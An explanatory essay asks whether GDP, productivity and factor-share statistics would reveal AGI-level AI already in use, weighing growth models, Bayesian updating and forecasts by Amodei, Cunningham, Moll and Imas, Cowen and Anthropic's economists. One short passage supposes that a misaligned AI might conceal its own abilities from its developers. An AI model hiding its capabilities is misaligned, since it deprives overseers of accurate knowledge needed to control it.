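# Would the economy show it if AGI-level AI were already deployed?

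## The claim that we would know, and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. The economy is one source of evidence, because a technology that could do most of the work of offices, laboratories and engineering departments ought to change how much a country produces, who earns what, and how fast new products appear. If none of that has changed, perhaps nobody has deployed such a technology.

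In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, remarked casually that if the world had a "country of geniuses in a data center", "we would know it". If he is right, officials can wait for the signs before they act, but if he is wrong, AGI-level systems could be in use for some time before anyone outside the industry had reason to think so.

Four economic measures matter for the argument. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that added labor and capital do not explain, and economists often use it as a rough gauge of technical progress. Factor shares are the fractions of income that go to workers and to owners of capital. These measures need not move together.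 If a firm replaced half its staff with AI and sold as much as before, it would add nothing to GDP, but its labor productivity would double, and money that used to go to salaries would go to whoever owns the machines.

### What Amodei had in mind

The phrase about geniuses comes from an essay on the good that AI might do. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead, to which he gives these properties:

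- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove open theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has, from video to mouse, keyboard and internet access, and it uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans.
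- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may hold them up.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some groups tuned for particular jobs.

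A million copies of an AGI-level AI working at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people, or a hundred million at a hundred times human speed.

Amodei's "country of geniuses" is a higher bar than AGI in the ordinary sense. A system might match skilled professionals at nearly everything and still fall short of a Nobel laureate, or it might cost so much to run that its owner could afford only a few thousand copies. So AGI-level systems could exist even if a country of geniuses does not. His definition also requires only that the computers used for training could run millions of copies, not that anyone is running them.

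Amodei made the remark sixteen months after the essay, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel thinks people use diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and jobs, as an excuse for things the models cannot do. Some people, Patel said, hold that the capabilities are in place and only slow diffusion hides that "we're basically at AGI". Amodei rejected this. If there were a country of geniuses, he said, everyone in the room would know it and "everyone in Washington would know it", though people in rural areas might not. He said it was "very clear" that "we don't have that now".

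When Amodei says "we would know it", the people he mentions are AI insiders and people in Washington. He does not mention output or wages, so reading the remark as a claim about GDP adds something he did not say. The rest of the interview also makes it doubtful that he would rely on such measures. He describes two fast exponentials, one in what the models can do and a later one in their spread through the economy. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive a year or two after the geniuses exist. He could stretch that to five years, "although I'm skeptical of that". On this account, the geniuses could exist for a year or more, with people in Washington aware of them, while the national accounts look ordinary.

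### The inference, premise by premise

Someone who does want to draw the conclusion from economic evidence needs an argument like this:

1. AGI-level systems at work in the economy would have large effects.
2. The effects would come soon after people put the systems to work.
3. Statistics, prices or other public records would capture the effects.
4. The records show no such effects.
5. So nobody has put AGI-level systems to work in the economy.

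The form is valid, so any quarrel has to be with a premise.

The case for large effects looks strongest when one takes the word AGI at face value. Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, does this with a textbook growth model. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, treats AGI as extra labor: 100 million human-equivalent AI workers to begin with, doubling every year. Output Y depends on capital K and labor L:

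Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here A is TFP, and the exponent on L is two-thirds, the share of income that workers receive. If L doubles and nothing else changes, Y is multiplied by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. (Cunningham's draft gives a gain of one third, which is less than the formula yields.) Capital then grows too, because a richer economy invests more, and soon output is roughly doubling every year.

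Cunningham uses the same set-up to defend the premise about speed. He supposes that adoption is so slow that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, a rate that would take twenty years to halve a fixed gap. But potential output is doubling every year, so 3.5% of the gap soon becomes a very large amount. He concludes that output would be well over double its starting level after five years. Calculated year by year, his assumptions give growth of about 3.5% in the first year and 10% in the second, and output nearly triples by the end of the fifth. Diffusion this slow would therefore obscure the signal for only a year or so.

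The claim depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Cunningham's AGI can do every task that any human can do, including physical work through robots. If some human input still holds up production, he replies, then AGI has not yet arrived. But with a system that excelled only at cognitive work, clinical trials would still take years and people would still have to pour concrete. Such bottlenecks could limit total output however cheap cognitive work became.

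Other economists accept that AI is advancing rapidly but doubt that its economic effects will come as soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline and note that Amodei has spoken of 10–15%. Even 4–5% growth would be hard to overlook once it arrived, so they disagree with him mostly about when the effects would come. *AGI is not a milestone* is more sceptical about speed. It argues that AGI would take decades to spread through society, as electricity, computing and the internet each did.

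The premise about records seems safe for the enormous effects Cunningham describes but much less safe for modest ones, since growth rates vary from year to year for many reasons unrelated to AI. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, writes that AI agents have improved exponentially while the broader economy "seems almost remarkably unchanged". Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, but a company can grow that fast for some time before it is large enough to alter a national total.

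### What "already here" can mean

People who say that AGI is already here may have any of several situations in mind, and the economy would look different in each.

The weakest sense of "deployed" is that the capability exists. A developer might finish training an AGI-level model in March and spend the next six months testing it. During those months the system exists, but it produces nothing for statistical agencies to count.

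Next, the developer may put copies to work inside its own laboratory, writing code and running experiments. It doesn't sell this work, so little of it appears directly in the national accounts. Outsiders might notice new models arriving faster, or they might hear only rumors. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) relays a story that Patel told in October 2026 about an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. The employee said he had inside information but, when asked what it was, said he couldn't talk about it.

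Once a system is on sale, there are prices, invoices and customers, and the seller's revenue may climb steeply. But most buyers will still be testing the product or waiting for their legal and security departments to approve it.

Finally, the system may have diffused through the economy, so that firms have reorganised around it, jobs have changed or disappeared, and competitors that ignored it are struggling. The premises about size and speed predict a clear movement in GDP, productivity and factor shares only at this stage.

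If national statistics show nothing unusual, that is therefore strong evidence against AGI-level AI being in wide use, some evidence against such a system having been on sale for years, and almost no evidence against one that has never left the laboratory. Amodei's witnesses cover more cases than the statistics do, because insiders and officials could learn of a laboratory system long before it earned any money.

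The claim that we would know has two possible exceptions. A company with AGI might hide it from competitors or governments and use it only in private. Or the AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers never intended, and capable enough to conceal its own abilities. Neither exception supports the idea that AGI has spread through the economy unnoticed, and better statistics would not help detect a system that hid its own abilities.

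### Definitions that settle the question in advance

Whether we can learn anything about the world from the inference also depends on how we define AGI. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, collects two quite different kinds of definition in its briefing *AGI*.

Most definitions of AGI describe capability. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind sets out five levels, from "Emerging", which is on a par with unskilled humans, to "Superhuman", which is better than all skilled humans. METR uses the term for AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that take months. "Automates" could mean either that the AI is able to do this work or that it already does it, and only the second meaning describes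 the state of the economy.

The other kind of definition is based on economic results. According to press reports, Microsoft and OpenAI set a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed 10% growth in world GDP.

Nadella's definition guarantees that "we would know it" is true. If AGI means 10% world growth, a year of ordinary growth proves that AGI is absent, without showing what any machine can do. Combined with the forecast by Moll and Imas, this definition implies that AGI would probably be absent until the second half of the 2030s at the earliest, even if every laboratory had a system that outperformed every economist. The profit threshold is also unreliable, because price competition could leave the maker of an AGI-level product with thin profits, and a company with an excellent but narrow product might make $100 billion.

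*The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) also defines its thresholds, including "minimal AGI", by how each level of capability would transform the economy. That is sensible for a theory of economic change, but it means that an economy that has had time to adjust and has not changed lacks minimal AGI more or less by definition. To use the economy as evidence, one has to define AGI without mentioning the economy's response, and then ask what that response would be.

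### How far quiet statistics should move a belief

The strength of that evidence can be put in numbers. The inputs below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI-level systems are already at work. Suppose also that without such systems the statistics would be quiet 95% of the time; the other 5% allows for booms with unrelated causes. Now the statistics come in, and they are quiet. How much should the 20% fall? That depends on how probable quiet statistics would be if the systems were at work. If deployment is recent, quiet might still be quite likely, say 70%. Bayes' rule then gives

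(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.90 ≈ 16%

Quiet statistics would be surprising if the systems had been at work for years. If the chance of seeing them in that case is 10%, the same calculation gives 0.02 / 0.78, or about 3%. The table also covers systems that work only inside a laboratory, and it has a column for what the same person should believe if the statistics showed a surge.

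| If the systems are at work, they have been so | Chance of quiet statistics | Belief after quiet statistics | Belief after a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| only inside a laboratory | 94% | 20% | 23% |
| in the economy, recently | 70% | 16% | 60% |
| in the economy, for years | 10% | 3% | 82% |

Economic figures that show no surge barely lower the probability that AGI-level AI was deployed recently, while a surge would triple it. The lack of a surge is therefore weakest as evidence about new models, such as one released last quarter.

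Economic statistics that show nothing unusual are also stronger evidence against long-standing deployment than against recent deployment. Someone who began by splitting the 20% probability of deployed AGI evenly between the two would end up with about 8% for recent deployment and 1% for long-standing deployment. Anyone who still believes AGI is deployed after several years of such statistics should believe either that it is new or that its effects are small.

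### Those who say it is here, and those who deny it

The economist Tyler Cowen believes the effects are small. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, he wrote in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." In the same post he called AGI "not much of a social event per se", because people would need a long time to learn to use it properly.

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, had already suggested that AI will raise economic growth by half a percentage point a year, and called this "very much a guess". The blurb for a later keynote, reproduced in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), gives the same figure, with growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%. At those rates, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. After one year the difference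 would be only half a percent, which would be hard to detect.

Cowen gives several reasons. Sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time, and many of them, including government and universities, will be slow to adopt AI or use it well. Human bottlenecks also matter more as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of regulatory approval becomes the limit. In joint work, the weakest performer can set the pace, and before long that will be the human. Higher IQ goes with only modestly higher wages, which suggests to him that more intelligence will not raise output dramatically. American growth has also stayed close to 2% through many upheavals, for reasons he admits he cannot model.

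If Cowen is right, the premise that AGI would have large economic effects fails, and statistics that show no unusual change are almost no evidence about whether AGI is already deployed. Cunningham replies to the point about IQ that his argument requires only more workers, not smarter ones. On bottlenecks, Cowen seems to have in mind a brilliant adviser surrounded by slow colleagues, while Cunningham seems to mean a machine that could replace the colleagues too.

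It is also doubtful that o3 was AGI in any demanding sense. Cowen's test was to ask the model many questions and then consider whether one had expected AGI to be much smarter. This tests conversation, which has turned out to be a poor guide to economic effect. Amodei had forecast systems that would be hard to distinguish from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and three years later Patel told him that the forecast had come true. Patel had assumed that such a system would automate large parts of white-collar work, but it had not. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, objected more bluntly at the time, accusing Cowen in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* of promoting AI without engaging with its limits.

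Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a bigger-sounding claim in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026: "The singularity is here." Clark (2026) uses "singularity" in *Import AI 477* to mean a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace, and he thinks 2026 brought convincing evidence that it has begun. He cites AI contributions to long-open mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He also says Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

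This does not contradict what Amodei had said eight months before. Clark's introduction to the text refers to "the early stages of the singularity", and he expects science in general to speed up "in the coming years". He says AI is already altering the world's economic trajectory, but a trajectory is where the economy is heading, and his best examples come from laboratories and software teams. The figure that drew headlines, US GDP of $44 trillion by 2030, is the extreme case among three Anthropic scenarios and not a prediction, as Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* points out. Clark also has a commercial interest in how people see the technology; Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

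Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist without that stake, holds a similar view. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes him as saying that the singularity has started and is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. His test is to imagine sending the news of recent weeks back twenty years and to ask whether it would have looked like the beginning of the singularity. This is a reasonable test of how surprising the capabilities are, but a reader in 2006 who saw only the GDP tables might have reached a different conclusion.

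Others who take AI very seriously deny that AGI had arrived by late 2026. In an October interview with Cowen, Patel said that systems that match people across all cognitive domains were "a couple years away". The Business Times reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with some of the shortest timelines in the field, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. That forecast implies that the group does not think such AI exists already.

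The economist Robin Hanson takes the missing economic effects as a reason to doubt that AI's underlying ability is general. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, from November 2026, he argues that AI has progressed quickly in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers, but has gained little traction in most other jobs. He also thinks enthusiasts overstate the gains in coding. If AI had made programmers much more productive, he says, their total wages should have risen noticeably, and they have not. That prediction holds only if cheaper software increases demand enough to raise total spending on programmers. Otherwise, programmers can become far more productive while their total pay stays flat or falls.

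## What growth theory predicts

How much a quiet economy should surprise anyone depends on how much extra output AGI-level systems would produce. The standard place to start is the formula that Cunningham used to turn capital and labor into output, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

### Counting AI workers

Suppose that capital K (buildings, machines, computers) and TFP A stay fixed, and that an AI can replace a human worker at any task. The United States has about 160 million workers. One million AI workers at ten times human speed, the equivalent of 10 million people, raise effective labor to 170 million. Output then grows by a factor of (170/160)^(2/3), or about 1.04, which is roughly two years of ordinary American growth. With fifty million AI workers at the same speed, effective labor is 660 million and output is about 2.6 times what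 it was.

Only the product of speed and headcount matters in this calculation. A million copies working at a hundred times human speed would raise national output by about 38%, the same as ten million copies at ten times human speed. If a laboratory could afford to run only 5,000 copies, each doing the work of a hundred people, output would rise by 0.2%, which is too small to detect in a year's GDP figures.

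The gains are smaller with capital held fixed than they would eventually be. In the fifty-million case, four times as much labor shares the same machines, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. The owners of the machines now earn 2.6 times as much from them, which gives them a strong reason to build more. If capital grows as much as labor has, output reaches 4.1 times its old level. The formula does not show how many years that takes.

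### Cunningham's route to an explosion

Cunningham gets his 100 million AI workers by counting one for each H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The world's AI computing power is likely to equal roughly that many H100s in 2030. He calls yearly doubling a conservative extrapolation, and recent data support him. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that raw computing capacity for AI in the United States more than tripled each year in 2024 and 2025.

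Doubling effective labor raises output by 59%, rather than the third he states. But 59% is too high for the early years, because he treats total labor as doubling from the start, when only the AI part of it does. With 160 million people and 100 million AIs, the total rises from 260 million to 360 million in the first year, or 38%. With capital fixed, output then grows by 24% in the first year and 54% in the fifth, and the rate approaches 59% as humans become a negligible part of the total. Even the first year's growth is about five times the 4.7% that the US reached in the best year of the dot-com boom.

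Cunningham next drops the assumption that TFP is constant and puts AI workers into research. He uses a growth model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones in which ideas get harder to find, so productivity keeps growing only if the research workforce does too. In that model, the long-run growth rate of TFP is proportional to the growth rate of research labor. If research labor grew by 100% a year instead of 5%, TFP growth would also be twenty times as fast, rising for example from 1% a year to 20%.

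That is a long-run result, and how long the economy would take to reach it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's economics team, takes an estimate of this from earlier empirical work. With that estimate, and research labor doubling every year, TFP growth would rise from 1% to about 4% after two years and 13% after five. This assumes that AI researchers can entirely replace human ones and that no experiment is delayed by a lack of equipment or patients, or by the length of a growing season.

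Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth. He doubts that regulation would do so sooner, because the rewards for evading it, or for moving somewhere without it, would be enormous. When he worked at OpenAI, he used to argue that companies can already hire workers cheaply over the internet but buy only a modest amount of this labor, so making it free might not change much. He now responds that cheap online labor differs in quality from the labor of the many well-paid people who could do their whole jobs online. This seems right for an AGI-level system, but it means that a great deal depends on whether the AI can really replace those people rather than the freelancers.

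Cunningham acknowledges that he is restating earlier work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, distinguish three routes to explosive growth, all of which start from the fact that people can build more AI but cannot quickly make more people. More AI can produce more ideas, which raise the output of everything else. It can also enlarge the total workforce, as in the headcount examples. The third route is a wave of rapid automation that gives the economy a temporary burst of growth. They find that standard models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace labor on most or all tasks, even with delays to investment. The temporary burst deserves more attention than it usually gets, because very fast growth might last only until firms had automated what they could.

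### When one input runs short

All of these results need AI to replace people nearly everywhere. Suppose instead that production takes two inputs, cognitive work C and physical work P, and that AI supplies only C. What matters then is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Below one, the scarcer input limits output. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula is

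Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

If C and P both start at 1, so does Y. If cognitive work then increases tenfold, output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As cognitive work grows without limit, the first term in the denominator approaches zero and output approaches 1 / 0.5 = 2. Even unlimited cognitive work only doubles the economy, because the amount of physical work stays the same.

Whether anyone would notice a doubling of output depends on how long it takes. If it happened in a single year, it would be unmistakable. Over ten years, it would add about 7% a year, still more than three times normal American growth. Over thirty years, it would add 2.3% a year.

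The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity, as the following table shows. The last column assumes the economy takes ten years to reach the ceiling.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the cognitive work | Output with unlimited cognitive work | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 7% |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 | 32% |
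| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | no limit | no limit |

An exchange between Tom Davidson and Benjamin Jones shows this sensitivity. Davidson's 2021 report examined whether advanced AI could bring growth of 30% a year. In a sceptical review, *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Jones said that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%, "taking the usual bottleneck parameter". Davidson replied that a standard value was an elasticity of two-thirds, at which output would quadruple. His arithmetic is correct for that value. Jones's 50% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37.

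The example also assumes that displaced cognitive workers stay idle. If half the workforce used to do cognitive work and all of them moved into physical work, P would double and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 4. But retraining accountants as electricians takes years, and robots might be able to do the physical work before then.

### Why productive sectors shrink

Benjamin Jones's main point is that "the things you get good at tend to disappear as their prices plummet," meaning that they shrink as a share of spending. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single combine. Yet farming has fallen from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, because food became so cheap that people spend most of their money on other things. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* reports that farms employed 40% of American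 workers in 1900 and employ under 2% today. Jones sees the same pattern in computing, where the cost of a calculation has fallen by a huge factor but overall growth has not accelerated.

The same thing happens in the two-input example, where half of all spending goes on cognitive work before AI. When the amount of cognitive work grows tenfold, its price falls so far that it accounts for only 9% of spending, and doubling it again raises output by just 5%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that sectors with slow productivity growth absorb a rising share of spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that it can keep overall growth steady even when AI has automated nearly everything, and can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

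So far, AI has not shrunk as a sector the way corn did. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the quality-adjusted output of AI grew by over 2,000% a year while spending on AI computing grew by over 140%. If that spending is a fair measure of what the output costs, the price per unit fell by almost nine-tenths each year, and buyers responded by spending more. A sector shrinks in Jones's sense only when demand stops responding so strongly to falling prices. Nobody knows at what price people will have as much AI as they want.

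Davidson objected that a lot of growth could come before that point. He argued that first-class medical advice, teaching and legal help are scarce now, and that everyone could have as much of them as they wanted without new roads or factories. Jones answered that he saw no reason for prices to lag behind quantities. He also argued that more machines would not solve some problems. For example, a self-driving car replaces the driver, but a thousand of them will not get anyone across town faster and may cause a traffic jam.

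Charles Jones has built much of the recent theory in this area and has also worked on "weak links", the tasks without which the rest of production is worth little. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) treats his work as a strong reason to expect modest effects for at least a decade or two, though Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

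Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti fitted such a model to American history and then ran it forward. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Their simulated futures vary widely. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites one in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. He complains that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised every part of the model, and that there is nothing particularly "AI" about it. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), finds even the paper's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, too slow. He expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. The 4% and 13% results both depend on how fast machines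 take over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti have to assume.

### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that theory allows explosive growth. They show that seemingly harmless parameter values can produce it in an extended version of the Solow model, the textbook model in which an economy saves part of its output and turns it into new capital. Normally each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are too few workers to go with it. Automation lets machines replace the workers too, so this limit weakens or disappears. Moll and Imas dispute the belief that explosive growth will happen soon. Amodei's forecast of 10–15% growth is far from the highest. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of growth of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham,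 2025) collects many such forecasts.

Moll and Imas begin by asking readers how much richer people will be in fifteen years. Someone who answers "twice as rich" has predicted growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. Moll and Imas think most people would choose lower numbers if asked this way, and they are probably right. But intuition about income levels is a weak guide to unprecedented events. Davidson answered a similar argument from Benjamin Jones by imagining economists in 1600 who heard a forecast of 3% growth. They could have objected that the economy would double every 25 years, which had never happened, and they would have been wrong.

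Moll and Imas say that five assumptions must all hold for double-digit growth to occur, and they expect some to fail.

One assumption is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. The history of technology adoption and Charles Jones's work on weak links both give reasons to doubt this. The best reply is that automation may not have to go so far. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from GATE, the group's own model of AI and the economy. In GATE, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, while growth above 30% requires automating around 50–70%. Epoch AI's researchers were surprised by how little automation it took. These results come from the model's default settings, so they show only that the assumption is stronger than necessary in one reasonable model.

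Moll and Imas also require that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Spending could move instead to messy jobs that machines handle badly, to scarce physical inputs, or to what Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls the relational sector, which includes services such as teaching, care and live performance, where the human provider is part of the value. He has some experimental evidence that people value this human involvement. Silicon Continent reports that the extra amount people would pay for exclusive ownership of a scarce good fell by half when the good came from a machine.

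Cunningham replies that people have spent two hundred years moving the other way, from local furniture-makers and musicians to catalog furniture and recordings. Even if some people insist on a human therapist, he adds, the output of every other good still doubles each year. That last point is true but does not answer the claim about GDP. If automated goods make up 5% of spending, doubling their output adds only about five percentage points to growth, and their share will keep falling if demand for them is limited. Cunningham's world would be extremely rich in machine-made goods, but its GDP statistics might show growth closer to that of a very good decade.

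Somebody must also buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. The worry that people would have no income to spend looks weaker to me than the one about spending patterns, since every dollar of output is income for a worker or an owner. Owners could still save more than firms wanted to invest, and a slump might follow. Anthropic's economists acknowledge that their model leaves out such effects. On investment, the strongest reply is Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that explosive growth still occurs with realistic delays, though a delay of several years matters a great deal to someone asking about the 2030s.

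Moll and Imas also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value. Charles Jones shares the concern that they might. When production depends on many weak links, breaking one is costly, and an AI that is superhuman at software could help someone attack the financial system. Defenders would have AI too, and losses would have to be vast to cancel growth of 10%. Attacks on that scale would lower GDP but make the arrival of powerful AI more obvious.

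Their remaining assumption is that AI automates research and development and so makes technology improve explosively. This assumption seems unnecessary. Cunningham's 59% comes from extra labor alone, with TFP constant. Anthropic's extreme scenario, which Moll and Imas cite, reaches 15% growth even though faster research across the economy adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030. That scenario does require AI to improve quickly, perhaps by helping with its own development, but it doesn't require explosive improvement in technology generally.

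So the list is less demanding than it looks. Five independent conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold only 17% of the time, but the odds improve when fewer conditions are strict and fast AI progress makes several of them more likely together. I still find the point about spending hard to answer, and it alone makes growth of 15% much less likely than a headcount suggests. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll bets $40,000 against 15% growth in US GDP per person in any year through 2033.

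Their baseline of 4–5% growth would itself be noticeable in economic data. An economy that grew by 4.5% a year instead of 2% would be about 2.5% larger than otherwise after one year, and 13% larger after five. A single year of such growth might be mistaken for an ordinary boom, but five in a row would be difficult to explain that way.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI adds productive capacity, but tasks remain poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Workers belong either to cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of Americans, or to all other occupations. AI affects only the cognitive ones.

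The model counts instances of tasks. Reviewing contracts is a task, and the review of one contract is an instance, which a firm may or may not do with AI. To a first approximation, the gain in TFP by 2030 is

0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labor's share of income, m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, d is the share of instances of those tasks that firms do with AI, and a is the log productivity gain on each such instance. In the middle scenario the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than TFP because the higher returns attract more capital.

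| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all instances done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of these that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
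| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The three scenarios come without probabilities. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Axios that they were "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). All three start from the mid-2026 readings of 14% for m and 10% for d, which mean that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's task instances. The extreme scenario requires that share to increase twentyfold in three and a half years.

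Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so GDP in late 2026 could not show which scenario the economy was in. The paper makes the same point about jobs, where the muted effects so far are consistent both with AI being a small technology and with it being at the very beginning of something extreme.

The formula can also describe an AGI-level system that few firms use. Suppose AI could do essentially all cognitive work, with the extreme scenario's productivity gains, but firms used it for only a tenth of the instances. TFP would be about 3% higher, the same as in the substantial scenario. If that gain arrived over three or four years, it would add less than one percentage point a year. Anton Korinek, the paper's lead author, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody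 uses it, which is consistent with the paper's formula.

Research plays a surprisingly small part in the model of Korinek and colleagues. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% above its path without AI. In Cunningham's model the number of AI researchers explodes, but here AI raises the research budget only by the same percentage as it raises GDP, so the scarce physical inputs that limit the economy also limit research. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that new ideas speed up automation, and they call their estimate a likely lower bound. They also leave out advanced robots, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

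Anthropic has an interest in these estimates because it sells the technology being assessed, and the prospect of an economy a third larger by 2030 is attractive to investors. Jack Clark helped originate the project and "provided direction throughout", according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. The company sent a draft to outside economists, including Moll, Cunningham and Benjamin Jones, without asking them to endorse the conclusions, and published criticism it received. Some thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest case understated what was already visible in the data, and more than one thought the model underestimated how far AI could speed up technological progress. The equations are public, so readers can check them without having to trust the company.

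Clark used the results more loosely in Bangkok. The model puts US GDP in 2030 at about $33.5 trillion in 2025 prices without AI, and at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion in the three scenarios. He cited only the largest figure. According to Financial Express, he admitted that it sounded far-fetched but said it followed from the technology continuing to get better, and that such growth would need new industries and inventions. The model does not support either remark very well. Even with better technology, GDP stays far below $44 trillion unless firms use AI for most of what it can do, and inventions contribute almost nothing by 2030. The extra output comes from doing existing kinds of work more cheaply, with much more capital.

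### Substitution and investment

Cunningham, Moll and Imas, and Anthropic's economists all use models from the same family. Their answers differ because they put in different numbers, which cannot be derived from theory.

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, taken from earlier work that traces back to a study of just three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates run from below one to above one, a range that includes both a hard ceiling on output and no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti use a still lower value than 0.5. Even a perfect estimate from past data might mislead, because it would describe how an economy substitutes between kinds of work that people do. An AGI-level system could redesign the work to need fewer scarce inputs.

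Growth theory's predictions also depend on how AGI is defined. Pascual Restrepo, an economist who studies automation, defines it as technology that lets computing systems do all the work an economy needs without human help. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Under his definition, people cannot be the lasting bottleneck, and computing power is the scarce resource. If AGI excels only at cognitive work, people still have bottleneck work to do as long as robots cannot do it.

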